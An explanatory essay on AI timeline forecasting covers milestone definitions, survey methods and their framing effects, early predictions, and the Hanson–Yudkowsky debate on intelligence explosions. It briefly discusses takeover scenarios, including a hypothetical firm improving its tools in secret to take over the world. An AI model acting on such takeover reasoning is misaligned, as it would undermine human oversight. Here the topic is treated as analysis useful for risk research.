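# Forecasting transformative AI: forecasters, effective altruists, rationalists and AI researchers

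## What is being forecast, and by whom

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of ability and how that will affect society. They focus mostly on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since the early 2000s, most of the detailed forecasts have come from a small set of people in the overlapping communities of forecasters, effective altruists and rationalists. AI researchers have disputed or ignored their work, answered their surveys, and sometimes joined them.

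Forecast dates for transformative AI have moved closer in recent years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, compared expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and found this shift in all of them. They also found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes that could be used to check a method, and that much of the apparent disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

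### The milestones

The broadest term is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. At the time he led Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and he wanted a term that would help decide what to fund. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI would count if it could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind such a change. It would also count if it could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half its wages. Finally, it would count if a technology with AI at its core, such as autonomous weapons, drove such a change.

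Transformative AI need not resemble a person. A system that could read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments, but do little else, might qualify. Open Philanthropy later found that most people misread the definition, perhaps because so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made a comparison to the industrial revolution sound ordinary.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The term describes a system's capabilities, regardless of its effects on the world. Forecasters need a far more exact definition if they want a question with a checkable answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,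 for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and timelines, uses two further milestones. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A company reaches the narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. This second milestone matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating.

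High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys, and its meaning has changed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The larger surveys that the researcher Katja Grace has led since 2016 use a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

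In Grace's 2023 survey, the researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the milestone. Their median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Part of that 69-year difference must come from the wording, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, where HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, the median was 2030. The 17-year gap between the two HLMI medians can't be attributed entirely to leaving out physical work, because the second group of forecasters was also different, having chosen to enter a prediction exercise about AI.

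A laboratory can also reach a milestone long before anyone outside notices. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### How to read a timeline

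A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. A careful one spreads probability over many years. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which the milestone has the highest probability of arriving, F(t) − F(t − 1).

A forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving next year, 15% the year after, 10% in the third year and 5% in the fourth, with the remaining 50% spread over the following decades. Next year is the most likely year, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive then. The median is the fourth year. Real timelines tend to be lopsided in this way because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could take any length of time. The long tail of late years makes the median later than the most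 likely year.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, formerly of OpenAI, is among the best-known forecasters who expect transformative AI to arrive early. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) breaks down his forecast for TED-AI from early 2026. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

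Newspapers have confused the most likely year in a forecast (the mode) with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, set their scenario of an intelligence explosion in what was then their most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model, the Guardian and several other papers compared the old mode with a new result based on medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects those articles. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

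A group's "median" is usually the middle answer among its members. Each respondent to Grace's surveys gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

Some medians are also conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Someone who held both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would not reach even odds until some years later, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be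 a poor summary.

### The forecasters and their critics

The rationalist community formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason better under uncertainty. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was a central figure, and the community worried about AI from the start. Rationalists like to put numbers on beliefs that other people leave vague. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is typical. In a post on the blog, *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do nine out of ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that is plainly smarter than the best humans in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years, and 75% that it takes less than ten.

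Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded one of their early organisations, Giving What We Can, in 2009 to help the world's poorest people. Much of the movement's money and talent has since gone into reducing risks from AI, with Open Philanthropy as the largest funder. Effective altruists use AI timelines to help decide which grants to make and which careers to pursue. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years ahead. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A book takes roughly five years to have any effect, so he reckons that a new one has about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

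Professional forecasters work on questions whose answers can later be checked. Superforecasters are those with a measured record of unusual accuracy in tournaments, mostly on events a few months or years away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "skilled generalist forecasters" and lists them separately from specialists in AI forecasting. Nobody knows how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, AI scientists, economists and the public. The website Metaculus pools predictions from anyone who wants to contribute. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

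AI researchers in universities and companies know the technology best, but few of them forecast it for a living. Karnofsky suspected in 2016 that survey respondents were giving off-the-cuff replies. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys, had 2,778 participants in its 2023 survey. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines and risk. Company leaders tend to predict early dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

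Scholars of AI ethics study the harm that existing systems do to particular people through biased decisions, surveillance or badly paid data work. They also study the power that AI gives to a few firms. They come from computer science, linguistics, law and the social sciences, and two of the best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Scholars in this group publish few timelines. Many think AGI is too ill-defined to forecast, or see talk of it as a distraction that benefits the companies selling AI.

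These groups overlap. In 2016 Karnofsky named Amodei, then an AI researcher, as one of three technical advisers on timelines. All three were close friends of Karnofsky's whom he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Grace, who has led the survey of AI researchers four times according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, also posts its results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Lifland published the AI risk forecasts of Samotsvety, a team of competitive forecasters, on the EA Forum before he worked on AI 2027. The forum's *AI forecasting* page lists Yudkowsky's essays, Open Philanthropy's reports and Metaculus announcements alongside many criticisms of all of them.

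Because the groups have not worked apart, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. For example, in the history of his forecasts that the AI Futures Project published, Lifland says he no longer remembers exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but he thinks spending time around people with shorter timelines was at least part of the reason.

### Timing, danger and policy

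Public debate about AI often conflates when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it is, and whether to race towards it or slow down. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This is an estimate of danger and does not include a date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person can hold this policy view with almost any forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

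People who expect AGI sooner are not always more pessimistic about AI. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the superforecasters had a slightly earlier median date for AGI than the experts (2047 against 2050), yet 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The three-year difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. AI may also become dangerous before AGI arrives, since a system well short of AGI could still help someone attack a computer network or misuse biology.

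There are two broad camps on policy. The racing camp favours building advanced AI fast, either because its members expect great benefits or because they think their own company or country must get there first. The cautionary camp favours slowing, pausing or setting conditions on the development of the most capable AI. Both camps contain people who expect AGI soon. Amodei, who runs a company that builds some of the most capable models, expects it soon, and so does Kokotajlo. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecasts that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and includes a call for the industry to pause or substantially slow its work.

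A forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to decide whether to speed up or slow down AI development. If AGI is two years off, someone who is sure that rivals will never stop has a reason to hurry, while someone who is sure that nobody can yet control such a system has a reason to halt. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 may see no need to slow down, or may want strict rules now because of what today's systems do. Even someone who thinks the danger is high can argue that a careful developer in the lead is safer than a careless one. The decision also depends on the odds of disaster, how competitors would behave and the harm delay would do.

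Policy does affect timing, though. A treaty that halted the training of new models would delay every milestone, so a forecaster has to choose whether to allow for one. The AI Futures Project was vague about this until August 2026. Since its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene and the milestone isn't reached in the forecast year, that alone will not prove the forecast wrong.

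## Predictions of machine intelligence before 2012

### The founders and their dates

The scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s were also the first to predict when it would succeed. Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it could do little except play chess.

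Muehlhauser (2016), who studied these predictions for Open Philanthropy, found two mistaken assumptions behind the optimism. Some founders believed that playing great chess relied on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so building a program that mastered chess would solve the rest. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think.

A few of the best-known quotations are weaker evidence of hype than they look. In the same passage as his twenty-year prediction, Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual, service and problem-solving jobs, so he may not have meant anything like human-level AI. The most extreme prediction comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least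 one basic factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

The American and British governments cut funding for AI before all the predicted dates had passed. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. The American military's research agency cut back at around the same time. Historians disagree about how bad the slump was. Nils Nilsson, himself an early AI researcher, remembered 1975 to 1985 as a boom, because money for practical applications made up for the cuts.

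Researchers became much more careful about predicting dates. John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, reportedly to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 he told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years". Large-scale funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task, and it made older researchers nervous. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if the field didn't restrain its promises. A later search of the literature found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

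### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, supplied the argument on which most later forecasts of runaway progress depend. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
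2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

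The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth also depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), until some physical limit stops the process. If every redesign takes two years, progress is steady and there is no explosion of this kind. If redesigns get harder faster than the machine improves, progress slows. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern over the others. His definition also compares the machine with one person, while many thousands of people work on designing computers.

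Good's predicted dates were as inaccurate as Simon's. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and in 1970 he moved to 1994, give or take ten years. His argument doesn't depend on any of these dates, which is probably why people kept using it after the dates had passed. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which many later users of the argument would reject.

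### Hardware trends and the futurists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, revived Good's argument at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Critics had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought it would make all existing models of the future useless. He also thought nobody could prevent it, because any government that banned the research would let someone else get the economic and military advantage first.

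Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, as Moravec had. In this method, a forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs (B) and how many a computer at some chosen price performs now (C). If computing power at that price doubles every d years, computers at that price will match the brain after d × log₂(B/C) years.

Extrapolating hardware growth can make a predicted date look more certain than the estimates behind it, because the date depends on the logarithm of the gap between computers and the brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If hardware keeps doubling every 18 months, a thousandfold gap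 takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50, so estimates that differ by a factor of ten million give dates 35 years apart. This calculation also leaves out software. Vinge expected software to be hard, and thought that thinking machines would probably arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

Moravec's forecast hardly changed in ten years. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, his 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level machines within fifty years, and his 1998 book *Robot* predicted them for 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the same style of reasoning to a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human.

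Readers of this work found each other in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and, later, SL4. They were mostly transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky was one of the most active. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute did more than any other organisation to spread the fear of advanced AI, but until 2006 its official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In 2007 it shifted its mission towards reducing the risk. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and also played a part in the founding of the AI company DeepMind.

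The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote many posts for it. These became the founding material of LessWrong, which the institute set up in 2009.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the bloggers Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in public over what would happen once AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange; "foom" was their word for a sudden leap in ability. They debated how fast AI would improve and whether one project would end up with most of the power, rather than when AGI would arrive.

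Yudkowsky expected a single AI to far surpass everything else within weeks or hours rather than years. He argued from the history of what he called optimization, the work of finding rare good designs among vast numbers of bad ones. Natural selection did this first, and human brains later did it far faster. In both cases the designs accumulated while the process that produced them barely changed. Evolution produced cats but still works in much the same way, and modern scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. The rare changes that did improve the process, such as sexual reproduction and writing, began new eras. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the process continually, so he thought past growth rates were a poor guide to how fast it would advance.

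Yudkowsky also addressed the objection that each improvement might be exponentially harder than the last. He replied that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and hadn't needed exponentially longer for each gain in intelligence. He admitted that all this was reasoning by analogy, which was good at best for qualitative predictions.

Hanson also expected an enormous acceleration. His extrapolation from earlier jumps in economic growth implied that the world economy might double about once a month. He thought the most likely route was brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain. But he expected many firms and people to share in the growth. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could take over the world, and compared it to a real project led by Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart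 saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argued that this was because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

Hanson also wrote that one competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help produce new ones, but shrinks when rivals can copy each other, share standards or depend on one another for supplies. Farming and industry had spread their gains much more widely than the earliest forms of life did, and he thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

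The Engelbart example is good evidence against the view that tools which improve tools are enough for a takeover. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he answered that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. The main disagreement was over whether an AI that redesigns its own thinking is another case of tools improving tools or something new, and there was no precedent to settle it. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while he was using long-established social science findings about innovation. His complaint was fair, but those findings all came from economies run by humans.

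Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, to debate whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson approved of someone preparing for a sudden takeover, as Yudkowsky was doing, and objected only that people who overrated its probability would neglect other problems. One part of Hanson's case has since weakened because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the argument for gradual progress in 2018, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

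### The first audits

By 2012 there were enough old predictions of AI to check their accuracy. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

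The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The one cluster was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and it contained 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that futurists expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

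They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failures is weaker than it sounds, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, and few of those were bound to be distant. Their better argument was that people become good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting AGI had ever had that chance. They also objected to forecasting AI directly from faster computers, which assumes that no new ideas are needed. Hard work is fairly predictable in a way that new ideas aren't. For example, mathematicians rarely tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem, would be solved.

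The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise at all. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the figures with the predictors sorted by occupation:

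| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 entries, shows the same split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Belief in early AGI may lead people into the field, or working in it may persuade them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a date in public tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Public predictions therefore probably make experts seem to expect AGI sooner than they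 do.

Another problem Muehlhauser found was that 46 of the collection's 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, the circle around the 1990s mailing lists, and a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012 that appeared mostly on LessWrong. The researchers who gathered the forecasts were working for Yudkowsky's institute. A search that started from the machine learning community might have found quite different predictions.

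Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was less widespread than people believe. It peaked between 1956 and 1973, and even then most AI papers gave no date for human-level AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% expected it to take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND. AI researchers mostly ignored him, but Muehlhauser judged him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser thought he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fifteen hours of research, but would probably have sided with Shannon after forty.

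## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Most of the predictions that Armstrong, Grace and Muehlhauser studied came from people who had volunteered a date. Learning what the rest of the field believed meant asking researchers who had never named a date in public. People close to the rationalist and effective altruist communities ran the best-known surveys. They took the danger from advanced AI seriously and wanted to know how many AI researchers did too.

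### The first polls

In the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, the British AI researcher Donald Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

In 2006 the organisers of an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College asked their audience when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". At a conference on AGI in 2009, 21 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test. The two surveys asked different questions, and their audiences also differed, since few people who think AGI is impossible attend a conference on it.

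Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider group in 2012 and 2013. Both were philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger from machines far cleverer than people, and the invitation told respondents that he would use their answers in it. The questionnaire avoided terms such as "AGI" and "singularity", which might have associated it with a particular camp, and used the newly coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied:

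| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of existential catastrophe, if HLMI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
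| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median for respondents from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups. Members of those groups knew them and were much more worried about catastrophe than the two technical groups were. The third and fourth rows better show what ordinary AI researchers believed in 2013, but they contain only 55 people.

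The groups disagreed even more about what would follow HLMI. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. Few in any group expected a sudden leap, and the overall median probability of this happening within two years was 10%.

People who thought the idea confused may have ignored Müller and Bostrom's survey. Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked the field's methods in 1965, refused to take part, saying that even writing such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply, but only three did. Those three answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than respondents did, though three people are too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom said that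 their survey measured opinion and did not produce well-founded predictions.

### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, began a much larger series in 2016. It invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about AGI. The first two surveys, in 2016 and 2022, drew on two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The third, in October 2023, added three conferences and a journal. For that survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered each participant $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate.

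AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared:

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

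These dates are what researchers believed in the year of each survey. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI hardly moved, but the wait did get shorter. As AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out, researchers in 2016 thought HLMI was 45 years away, and six years later they thought it was 37 years away. (That article gives the 2022 date as 2059, which later corrections to the code changed to 2060.)

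The forecast date then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying more conferences doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

The same researchers changed their minds much less about specific tasks. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Perhaps the excitement of 2023 affected the distant dates more. But a small change in the expected speed of progress also moves distant dates more than near ones, so some difference is reasonable.

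AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The result that later attracted the most attention was the median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

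### From three answers to one date

To see how AI Impacts turns a respondent's three answers into a curve, suppose that someone in October 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. To fill in the years between, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. For this respondent, a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years is very close:

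F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) × e^(−t/18)

Here t is the number of years after the survey. The formula gives 10.7% at 10 years, 49.6% at 30 and 90.0% at 70. It also gives probabilities the respondent never stated, such as about 30% by 2043.

The analysts then average everyone's curves. Suppose the only other respondent has a curve of the same shape that reaches 50% after 5 years. By 2034, the first respondent's curve is at 13% and the second's is at 88%, so the average has just passed 50% and the group's forecast is 2034. Taking the midpoint of the two respondents' own 50% dates, 2028 and 2053, would also be reasonable, but it measures something slightly different and gives about 2040.

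Averaging also affects the early dates. In this example the group's curve passes 10% within two and a half years, although the first respondent puts the chance by then below 1%. Similarly, a minority who expected HLMI very soon could have produced most of the 10% chance by 2027 in the 2023 result, so a typical researcher may have given a lower one.

In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones, which is contradictory because a machine invented by 2033 would also have been invented by 2043. The analysts removed those answers. Other participants entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, which was easy to correct. The analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

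Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data because the results depend so much on these choices. AI Impacts (2024) published his report in December 2024, along with new charts and the code. Anyone who distrusts the gamma distribution or the averaging can now replace them and see how much the results change. This addresses complaints about the statistics well, but it can't help if the survey answers themselves are unreliable.

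### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts tested its own questions by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received three periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and supplied the probabilities. To be consistent, the respondent in the example above would have to answer about 11%, 30% and 65% in the second version.

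The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of the two versions, so both groups should have produced almost the same forecast. In 2023, the group that supplied years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, and the group that supplied probabilities reached it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts. AI Impacts weights them equally because nobody knows which version is more accurate.

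The change in wording therefore moved the forecast date by 17 years, more than the AI progress of the previous 14 months had. The shift between 2022 and 2023 still looks real, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Separate groups answered the two questions, so individual researchers needn't have contradicted themselves, but the field as a whole gave different answers to what looks like the same question.

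Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. People who received the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have forgotten that the question was about what machines could do, and answered when employers would replace all workers. The word "tasks" may have made people think of work at a computer, while "occupations" made them think of physical work such as plumbing.

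Even specialists mix up the definitions of HLMI. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the gap as being between full automation and a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That was Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, a much easier milestone than the one AI Impacts uses. A long gap would be far less surprising under that definition.

In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, but an even chance of doing every task better than people (HLMI) within 24. These forecasts are inconsistent, because HLMI would include solving the problem. The three-year difference is small beside the other framing effects, but it suggests that respondents didn't estimate the date for HLMI by considering the individual tasks involved.

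In the 2023 survey, AI researchers seemed to think machines might well outdo people at everything within a few decades, but to have no settled view of when. The survey can't support a claim that depends on the difference between 2040 and 2060.

### Who answers and who asks

The response rate was 15%, so the 85% who did not reply could have changed the result. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The emails still revealed some information about the survey, because they linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the researchers.

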